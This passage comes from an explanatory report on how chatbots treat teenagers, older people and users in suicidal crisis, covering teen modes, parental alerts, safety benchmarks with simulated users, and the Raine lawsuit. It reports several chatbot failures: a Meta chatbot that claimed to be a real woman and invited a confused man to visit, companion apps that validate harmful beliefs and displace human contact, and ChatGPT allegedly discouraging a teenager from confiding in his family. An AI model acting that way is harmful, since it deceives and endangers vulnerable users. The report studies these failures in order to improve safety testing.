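Some misses have nothing to do with that trade-off. In tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, run in the summer and autumn of 2026, testers registered some accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds. None moved to teen mode over many days, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A few test accounts aren't enough to estimate an error rate, and adult testers may not use ChatGPT at the hours or in the ways that teenagers do. But a user saying they are 13 is about the clearest signal a product can get, and it could at least respond by asking for proof of age.

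### Limits on companion chat

OpenAI made teen mode a named product, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists stronger safeguards on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content. ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language with teenagers, discourage emotional dependence and never imply that it has feelings. Parents with a linked account may be able to switch off one of the content filters, but teenagers can't.

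Other companies have taken different approaches:

- Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025. Later that year it announced that it would remove open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18, a step it said it did not take lightly, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.
- Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.
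- Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults. In December 2025 it described a classifier that flags people who say they are younger, so that it can review and close their accounts.
- Google lets teenagers use Gemini, and in August 2026 it turned the chatbot on in Google Classroom for schools, as Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports.

People who want to keep minors away from AI companions argue that these products "are designed to create emotional attachment and dependency", as Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said in a 2025 statement. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, replies that teenagers without a safe product will go to a less safe one. Some probably will, but Jonas's argument is a much stronger case for letting teenagers use a chatbot for homework or advice than for giving them an AI girlfriend.

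The value of a separate version for minors also depends on whether it is safe. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed a separate experience for minors in principle and asked for evidence that it works. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role play held up, but it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. A company can check a ban on sexual content fairly easily, but limiting warmth is harder because it is a matter of degree and often makes a reply helpful.

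After the launch, ChatGPT also missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that psychiatrists had judged in advance to be necessary. Common Sense Media rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The organisation had advised OpenAI on its parental controls in 2025, so it did not start out opposed to the project. Its before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of teen mode from that of other changes to the model over the same weeks.

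The homework features show how weak a default can be. When testers asked for a finished assignment outside study mode, a reminder offering tutoring appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT still did the assignment in all 80 runs, up from about 80% of runs before the launch. A teenager with an essay due in fifteen minutes has good reason to dismiss the reminder. Quiet hours don't depend on the teenager's willpower, because they block a teenager with a linked account from using ChatGPT at all.

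### From a message to an alert

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets an adult choose someone whom ChatGPT may alert about a risk of suicide. Suppose a 30-year-old woman chooses her sister. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes what happens:

1. The woman enters her sister's email address in the settings. Her sister must be an adult and has a week to accept. Each account can have one contact.

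2. Months later, automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the woman may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious concern.

3. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her sister. It also suggests ways to start the conversation herself. If she does not get this notice, no reviewer reads the chat and her sister hears nothing.

4. Trained people review the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.

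5. If they find a serious concern, her sister gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the general reason, asks her to check in, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. It includes no part of the chat.

Telling the woman first gives her a chance to call her sister before the company does. It also gives her time to remove her sister as a contact in the settings, and OpenAI doesn't explain on its pages about the feature whether that would stop the alert. Removals could be delayed until the next day, just as users can tighten self-set time limits at once but loosen them only after a delay.

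The greater weakness is that the feature protects only people who set it up. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter and several other users found that ChatGPT had never told them about it. ChatGPT did not mention it to a colleague who opened a new account either, and when she asked, it at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice mode. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

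The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that members of her peer support groups, who have experienced suicidal thoughts, had asked for a trusted contact they could choose in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone about such thoughts will name a contact, because they often believe they are a burden. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Asking for a contact when users create an account, as doctors ask for an emergency contact, would reach people who don't expect to need help.

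Alerts to parents are on by default once a parent's account is linked to a teenager's. OpenAI's guide *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three triggers: a serious self-harm concern, signs of disordered eating, and the closure of the teenager's account over violent conversations. Reviewers check the first two before any alert goes out. The parent learns the type of concern but sees none of the conversation. Adults get a warning before a review, but the guide mentions no such warning for teenagers.

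Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, and ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does so. The alerts also stop when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18. A suicidal teenager is in no less danger after turning 18, but from then on nobody receives an alert unless the user sets up a trusted contact.

### Alerts that did not arrive

Common Sense Media tested the parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Testers played teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour.

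Alerts did arrive on two accounts that testers had used for weeks. On the first account, tested before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after it. On the second, tested after the launch, both alerts came within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework would have little protection the first time they turned to it in a crisis.

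OpenAI told the testers that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Only some of the test accounts had been linked for that long, so the delay weakens the finding but does not fully explain it. The delay is also a gap in protection, because a parent who links accounts when something seems wrong may get no alert during those first few hours.

OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it would rather alert a parent when there was no real danger than stay silent, but the system usually sent no alert in Common Sense Media's tests.

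Even an alert that works as intended is slow. A review that takes an hour comes too late for someone who goes from first thinking of suicide to attempting it within minutes. An alert could still help someone whose crisis builds over days, but the chatbot's reply matters more in the first few minutes. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure, so faster alerts are possible, at least for a small service.

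### When the person alerted is the danger

Common Sense Media's test included a fictional 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father. If he were the linked parent, he would receive an alert that she had discussed suicide. He could punish her or take away her phone, and she might conclude that asking for help had made things worse.

Suppose an alert does 10 units of good when the parent responds well and 30 units of harm when the parent is abusive. Alerting is worthwhile on average if more than 75% of parents would respond well. Most groups of parents would probably meet that threshold, but abuse can put a teenager in crisis, so abusive parents will be more common among those who get alerts than among parents in general.

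Reviewers have already read the flagged conversation, so they may know that the teenager is afraid of a parent. If so, they could withhold the alert and suggest another source of help, such as a child-protection helpline. A teenager could also name a different adult in advance. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring this option "with parental oversight", but that could let an abusive parent veto an aunt or teacher who might help. Trusted Contact is still for adults only.

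Adults choose their own contact, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a controlling partner can insist on being chosen. The alert contains no transcript, but the partner would still learn that suicide had come up.

Fear of an alert can also stop people from confiding at all. Teenagers who most want to hide something from a parent have the strongest reason to refuse the link. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* predicted that linking would be a hard sell before the controls existed. A teenager may move to a chatbot with no alerts and perhaps no crisis training, in which case the alert system has made them less safe. Leaving the transcript out of an alert helps those who mind a parent reading their words, but it does little for those who don't want the parent to know anything.

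It is uncertain how many users fall silent for this reason. A company could get some evidence by comparing how often teenagers disclose distress before and after their accounts are linked, but some families may link accounts because of a crisis, which could skew the comparison.

### Police and emergency services

In August 2025, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A month later, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said alerting the authorities might be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

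OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says the company notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, a means and a time. For self-harm, it describes crisis resources and advice to seek emergency help, but no police referral. The public rule for adults who endanger only themselves therefore appears unchanged since 2025, except that they can now choose a trusted contact. For teenagers, OpenAI's current guide tells parents to call emergency services and doesn't mention the company making that call.

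OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so it's unclear whether any concerned suicide. OpenAI is also preparing to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and to pause accounts after several such conversations. That may stop someone planning an attack, but it would also cut off users frightened by their own violent thoughts.

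One argument for referring suicidal users is that a human therapist would have to act, a comparison Axios made about a 29-year-old woman who had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. But a therapist knows the patient's name and history and can ask more questions before deciding. Futurism asked how OpenAI would find a user's exact location, and how it would stop people from impersonating someone else to send armed police to that person's door.

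Scale is another obstacle. If 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, referring just 1% of them would mean 18,000 referrals a week. OpenAI made about 15 in the third quarter. Police visits can also end badly, so a company that started referring self-harm cases would need a far more accurate detector and an emergency service that sends clinicians where possible.

### Treating adults as adults

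In October 2025, Altman said that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said OpenAI now had better safety tools, so it planned to relax the restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults".

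The complaint has some merit. Adults who use a chatbot to write dark fiction or talk through a divorce gain nothing from a refusal designed for someone else, and users had already objected when ChatGPT moved emotional conversations to another model. But the plan for erotica relied on the age prediction system. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, according to The Decoder, and the company later postponed the launch indefinitely.

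Better age prediction would not solve the problem, because age is a poor indicator of who is in crisis. The woman in NPR's account, who confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT, was 29. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who spiralled into false beliefs, were also adults. If minors are a twelfth of ChatGPT's users and three times as likely as adults to be in crisis, nearly four in five users in crisis are adults.

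Altman's position is therefore reasonable for content that is unsuitable for children but harmless to most adults. It is a poor reason to relax protections triggered by signs of distress in users of any age. A chatbot can write explicit fiction for an adult and still reply carefully if that adult says they want to die.

Romantic chat is harder to set a default for. One adult may enjoy a relationship with a chatbot for years while another becomes more isolated and more attached every week, and an identity check can't distinguish between them. A product could allow romance for adults but keep the break reminders, never use guilt to keep them chatting, and drop the romantic role if they show signs of a crisis.

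### A confused older user

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke. He exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with a Meta chatbot that played a young woman. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. His family tried to keep him at home, but he set out to catch a train, fell on the way and died three days later. A notice at the top of the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen.

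None of the age-based protections would have applied to him. Trusted Contact would not have helped either, because it covers only suicide, and his family already knew about the trip. A rule that a chatbot never claims to be a real person or invites anyone to meet it would have addressed his mistake directly. Nobody would have needed to identify him as vulnerable, and other users would have lost very little.

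Extra monitoring for older people raises the same problems as alerts about teenagers, except that older people are adults with the right to make their own decisions. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical older adult who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, become confused, had side effects or decided to stop taking it. An alert to a daughter could protect someone who is confused, but it would reveal a private decision if the person had chosen to stop.

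The assistant could first ask why the person skipped the dose. If the person doesn't answer, or the answer makes no sense, it could contact someone the person chose earlier, for the purposes they agreed to. As with a trusted contact, it is best to choose this person before the need arises. For someone whose memory is starting to fail, the product should raise the subject early and ask from time to time whether the arrangement still suits them.

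## Testing with users who err or are in crisis

The easiest way to test a chatbot's safety is to ask it clear, single questions and grade the answers. A company can repeat such a test cheaply on every new model. But each question already contains a complete and accurate account of the problem, which people who err or are in crisis often can't give. The test also doesn't check whether users can understand the answer or act on it.

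### Medical advice with and without people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much leaving users out of a test affects its results. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through one or two scenarios each, as though they had the symptoms themselves. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which were leading models at the time, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted health website.

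| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot.

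Part of the loss came from users giving the chatbot incomplete information. The models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users had left out important information in their first message. Seven of the 16 mentioned more symptoms later.

The rest of the loss in accuracy came after the chatbot had answered. It suggested 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. Users often left out a correct condition that the chatbot had suggested.

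A small change in wording could also change the advice. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Testers who ask the question only once would see only one of these replies.

Models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the matching scenario right.

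The participants earned £2.25 for imagining they had symptoms they had just read about, so the trial can't show how people choose when they are frightened or in pain. The models are also old now. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on exams, but are unsure whether people using them will do better.

A chatbot could get some of the missing information by asking for it, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper tests whether models resembling ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude ask key questions before they give advice, and whether a short instruction makes them do so. This addresses one cause of the failures, but the tests don't involve real users. Only repeating the trial with current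 models and real users could show whether the gap has narrowed.

### Simulated users in a suicidal crisis

Researchers can't ethically recruit suicidal people to find out whether a chatbot will harm them, so they often use a language model to play the user. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, did this with MIRROR-Eval, a test developed mainly at a Singapore government agency and published in October 2026. It works as follows:

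1. The researchers wrote six user profiles, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow. Each has a history, a way of speaking and reasons for distress.
2. Each profile has two stages. In one, the user has suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other the user is explicitly planning suicide.
3. A language model plays the user for 20 turns with the public version of a chatbot. It does this ten times for each profile and stage.
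4. Another model, GPT-5.4, acts as judge. It labels how well each reply recognises the danger and flags nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs or displacing human contact. It also labels seven kinds of protective behaviour.

The eight product configurations bring the total to 8 × 6 × 2 × 10 = 960 conversations. Three of the configurations are characters on the companion app Character.AI. The table shows only harmful flags, and the approximate averages are calculated from other figures in the paper.

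| Product | Average flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 17.4 | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | about 16 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | about 15 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

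The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and the general chatbots 5.0. Grok accounts for more than half of the general chatbots' flags, so the type of product is a poor guide to how any single product performs. A character's label is also a poor guide. The "Therapist", which a person in crisis might well choose, reached five flags more often than the "Bully Cheerleader".

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had low average flag counts, yet 48% and 47% of their conversations contained at least one flag. Each conversation has 20 replies, so a low rate of flags per reply can still affect many conversations. Claude averaged 1.4 flags per conversation, or about one for every 14 replies, so at least 93% of its replies had none. If 7% of replies were flagged at random, about 77% of conversations would contain at least one flag. The true share was lower because the flags were concentrated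 in fewer conversations. Of Claude's 120 conversations, 64 had no flags and the other 56 averaged about three each.

Liao and colleagues describe the remaining flags for Claude and GPT-5.5 as isolated miscalibrations. That fits many of the conversations, but 12 of Claude's and 20 of GPT-5.5's had at least five flags. Reporting only the share of safe replies would hide these conversations, while reporting only the share of conversations with any flag would make Claude look far closer to Replika than it is.

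The count also gives every flag equal weight, although minimising someone's distress is usually less dangerous than encouraging a suicide plan. A conversation without flags isn't necessarily good, because a chatbot can avoid all nine harmful behaviours without offering any useful help.

Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe response. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of all its conversations had five or more flags. A test that checks only whether a chatbot notices suicidal thoughts would miss this failure.

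Results also depend on the stage tested. GPT-5.5 did better when the user had an explicit plan, and the share of its conversations reaching five flags fell from 23% to 10%. Replika did worse, and its average rose from 6 flags to 18. Testing only one stage would therefore make one of the two look safer than it is across both. Some of the difference may come from the judge, which may be more sensitive to explicit language.

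### The same request from different users

Since the same reply can help one user and harm another, a test has to specify who is asking.

In their February 2026 audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A judge model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was from 1 to 10.

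The chatbots' behaviour was more concerning with these users than with simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things. Scores for concerning behaviour were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also rose as conversations went on, consistent with the weakening of safeguards described earlier. A company that tests only with users who seem well will therefore overestimate how safely its product treats people who are unwell.

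The audit can't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the model playing the user had instructions to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but most real users aren't trying to make the model fail.

The audit's ranking of chatbots also depends on which company's models did the testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest and best score, 1.02, when Anthropic models played both the user and the judge. Its score rose to 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 played both roles. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that its lead did not come from favouritism, because the runner-up, GPT-5, had scored 3.02. But GPT-5 got that score from the Anthropic models, so the comparison does not rule out favouritism. Testing every chatbot with both sets of models would settle the question.

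In *Safer for Whom?* (November 2026), Wang, Chu and colleagues changed only what the chatbot was told about the user. They put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three models that anyone can download: Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6. Each model answered every question once without a self-description from the user and 16 times with a short one. The descriptions varied the user's race, gender and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), and 70% also indicated an eating disorder. Claude graded the answers for seven kinds of risk, and the researchers turned its grades into a safety score from 0 to 100%.

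High-risk answers were about twice as common when the question came without a description. When the user disclosed an eating disorder, the average safety score rose by 10 to 14 points. The models could give safer answers, but often did not when the only signs of illness were in the question itself. People with eating disorders may see their behaviour as progress towards a goal rather than an illness to disclose, so a test in which every user states a diagnosis leaves out some of those who most need protection.

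Users with a low BMI got much safer answers than users with a high one. The gap was about 15 points for two models and 25 for Qwen. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since weight-loss advice is dangerous for anyone already underweight. But the questions were identical and came from an eating-disorder forum, and heavier people can have eating disorders too. Women also got safer answers than men, and White users got safer answers than Black or Asian users, though these gaps were mostly under five points. An overall average would not show any of these gaps, so a company should also report the score of the worst-protected group.

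### Checking the judge

In MIRROR-Eval, six experts mostly agreed with the definitions of the behaviours that the judge, GPT-5.4, was meant to flag. They did not check whether it had applied those definitions correctly to the conversations. Even with a good definition of "validating harmful beliefs", a judge could flag ordinary sympathy by mistake.

Only four of the six experts accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", one of the two definitions they disputed. Liao and colleagues revised the definitions afterwards. In the companion apps, flags for this behaviour rose from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation when users moved from thoughts to planning, the largest rise for any behaviour. The rise may be real, but human checks of the labels would be most useful here.

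Another test, VERA-MH, has had such a check. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and an AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

The judge was less reliable on the most serious failures. Depending on the model, it caught 77% to 85% of the cases that most of the clinicians had rated as having a high potential for harm. It raised false alarms at about the same rate as it underrated harm. These errors partly cancel out in a total, so the judge is better suited to comparing products than to finding every dangerous conversation. The clinicians and researchers all worked for the mental health company Spring Health, and clinicians from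 different backgrounds might agree less.

The clinicians also found the simulated users' way of communicating only "somewhat realistic" on average. The researchers had told some simulated users to be open about their suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of openness only 37% of the time. A test may therefore contain fewer simulated users who hide their distress than its designers planned. In the February audit, by contrast, 27 clinicians rated the realism of the simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 on average, so the quality of the simulation seems to vary a lot between tests.

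A judge can also make mistakes because it lacks context. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of severe harm. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge, rated 37% of the graded replies as making further harm more likely. It received a summary of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it could miss relevant details, just as a detector that reads one message at a time can.

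### When the experts disagree

Checking a judge against clinicians assumes that the clinicians agree on what a good reply is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three psychiatrists. They trained together for 90 minutes, then each rated the same 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, using five-point scales.

Their agreement was poor on every quality. Scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a measure with a maximum of 1, where anything below 0.40 is considered poor. They disagreed most about replies on suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, and least about replies on attention deficit disorder. The measure gives lower scores when all the replies are of similar quality, and the ratings typically differed from their average by only about half a point. But some of the differences were much larger and very consistent.

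The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that this colleague gave a 4. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which is neither psychiatrist's opinion. Adding more raters would not fix this, since the average would mostly reflect how many raters of each kind the company had hired.

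The clinicians in the VERA-MH study probably agreed more because their questions were more specific, such as whether a chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. But specific questions can miss other faults in a reply. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat", and such a reply could still ask the right question and give the right phone number. The compliance scores that companies calculate with their own standards can miss faults in the same way. It makes sense to use specific questions for the rules that every chatbot must follow, and to publish the range of opinions on everything else.

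Comparing an AI judge's labels with even one clinician's can reveal a bias in the judge. In the eating-disorder study, Claude gave the same risk label as a clinician 74% of the time, a lower one 18% of the time and a higher one 7% of the time. If the clinician was right, the models' answers were more dangerous than their scores suggest. However, Claude had seen the users' questions and the clinician had not, which may explain some of the difference.

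### An audit of real conversations

Bean and colleagues also repeated their medical trial with simulated patients, and the results show that simulations can mislead. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real people's success. GPT-4o played the patients, and newer models may be more realistic, but a company can only find out by comparing them with real users.

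In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. They first ran four published tests on Ash and six general models. In two of the tests, which used plainly unsafe requests and attempts to talk the models out of their rules, every model scored close to 100%. In another, Ash gave harmful answers to 6% of the prompts, while the general models did so for 18% to 52%. A near-perfect score on the easier tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on harder ones.

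The researchers then sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An AI judge screened them for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians read the conversations that the judge flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed.

| Stage of the audit | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
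| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, but Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The December figures are lower partly because the researchers made the threshold for flagging a conversation stricter. The judge assessed each conversation four times, and the number of positive results needed for a flag rose from one in September to three in December.

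Ash's classifier missed 80 confirmed cases. It caught 456 conversations, some of which may not have been real cases, so it found at most 85% of the cases in the flagged group. But Ash itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations, which is a strong argument for two independent safeguards. The other three involved self-injury, not suicide risk. In one, the user had received crisis resources a week earlier and said the conversation had eased the urge.

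Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, so Ash could hardly have failed in those. Without them, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. This rate is still low, but it covers only conversations the judge had flagged.

To look for cases the judge had missed, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the automatic results. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that unhandled cases make up no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations contained a case, and six successes out of six are compatible with Ash failing in as many as 39% of such cases. Showing with the same confidence that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of cases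 would take about 59 cases without a failure. At a rate of 1%, clinicians would have to read about 5,900 conversations to find that many.

These results are compatible with those of MIRROR-Eval, where even the best chatbots had a flag in nearly half of their conversations. Every user in MIRROR-Eval was suicidal, and the judge checked every reply for nine kinds of harm. The Ash audit measured only whether the user received crisis resources, so a chatbot that gives a helpline number and then agrees that the user is a burden would pass the audit but fail MIRROR-Eval.

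Real conversations contain things that a simulation is unlikely to produce. One user had explained a private code for self-harm and later wrote only in that code. The classifier missed these messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly. An audit like this could also score all nine of MIRROR-Eval's harmful behaviours, which would show whether the simulated failures occur with real users. It should involve independent reviewers, since four of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

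### Whether users come to less harm

These tests, like the companies' own scores, don't measure what happens to users after the conversation ends. Stamatis and colleagues say that their audit measures whether the chatbot behaves safely, and that studies of users' outcomes are still needed.

The outcomes of ordinary errors are fairly easy to measure. A company could randomly give some users a bin that keeps deleted items for thirty days and count how many permanently lose something they wanted. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands came close to this because it recorded people's actions as well as the model's. For medical advice, Bean and colleagues recommend testing with people in increasingly realistic conditions once a chatbot has succeeded with invented scenarios.

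A trial for users in crisis is harder but possible. Suppose a company wants to test whether a new crisis response prevents suicide attempts. It could not withhold a protection already known to work, but most new features reach users in stages, so the company could choose at random who gets the new response first. Users would agree to take part while they are well. Researchers outside the company would ask them about their health over the next three months and, with permission, check hospital records. The researchers would stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse.

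Such a trial has to be large. If 1% of participants would otherwise attempt suicide within three months and the feature prevents a fifth of those attempts, the trial needs about 35,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 41% answer the follow-up, as in the Koko trial, the company would have to enrol about 170,000 people in total. Deaths are much rarer than attempts, so a trial that counted only deaths could need millions of participants.

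Measuring a more common outcome allows a much smaller trial. If 30% of users in crisis normally speak to another person within a day and the feature raises this to 33%, about 3,800 people in each group are enough to detect the difference. More contact with people doesn't prove that fewer users come to harm, but it is closer to what matters than a judge's score.

The company should assign users to the trial's two groups before anyone is in crisis. If it enrolled only people its detector had flagged, the trial would leave out everyone the detector misses, and the feature would look more protective than it is.

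## Legal responsibility when a user errs or is in crisis

Courts and legislators already have to decide who is responsible when a user makes a mistake or is in crisis. They can't wait for trials of that size, so they often have to decide without knowing how much a safer design would have helped.

The main legal question is whether a company is liable only for harm from intended use or also for harm from foreseeable misuse. American product liability law generally covers both. Car manufacturers, for example, have to design cars that protect people in a crash, because crashes are predictable even though they aren't an intended use. A chatbot company can likewise predict that some users will delete the wrong folder, trust a false answer or message the chatbot while suicidal.

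### Design defects, warnings and causation

A product has a design defect if it is unreasonably dangerous even when it works as designed. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI sets out California's two tests for this. A design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This test weighs much the same things as Camerer's formula for protective measures.

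A manufacturer fails to warn when it does not adequately tell users about a danger it knew of or could have known of. For either claim, the plaintiff must also prove causation. In California, the defect or missing warning must have been a substantial factor in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Research on ignored warnings can help either the company or the user in a legal dispute. If an agent permanently deletes someone's photographs without a warning, the company can argue that the user would have ignored one anyway. But the same research supports the user's claim that the product should have kept deleted photographs in a bin for thirty days.

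This user might still recover nothing in an American court, because product liability there mainly covers injuries and physical damage, and the contract the user accepted may rule out other claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, is broader. It counts software as a product, takes reasonably foreseeable use into account and covers the destruction of private data.

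A careless user can still win a claim against the company. California juries can divide responsibility, so if the loss is $100,000 and the jury finds the user 30% responsible, the company owes $70,000. Courts expect more care from professionals. When lawyers filed citations that a chatbot had invented, judges punished the lawyers, whose job includes checking their sources.

### What the Raine family alleges

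Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claim design defects, failure to warn and negligence, and they want changes to the product as well as damages.

Adam's family mainly allege that OpenAI deliberately removed a protection. In their account, ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to give users who raised the subject "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025 it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family says that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

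Adam's family also alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 23 of his messages with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The family argues that a safer design was feasible, since ChatGPT automatically refused requests that would violate copyright.

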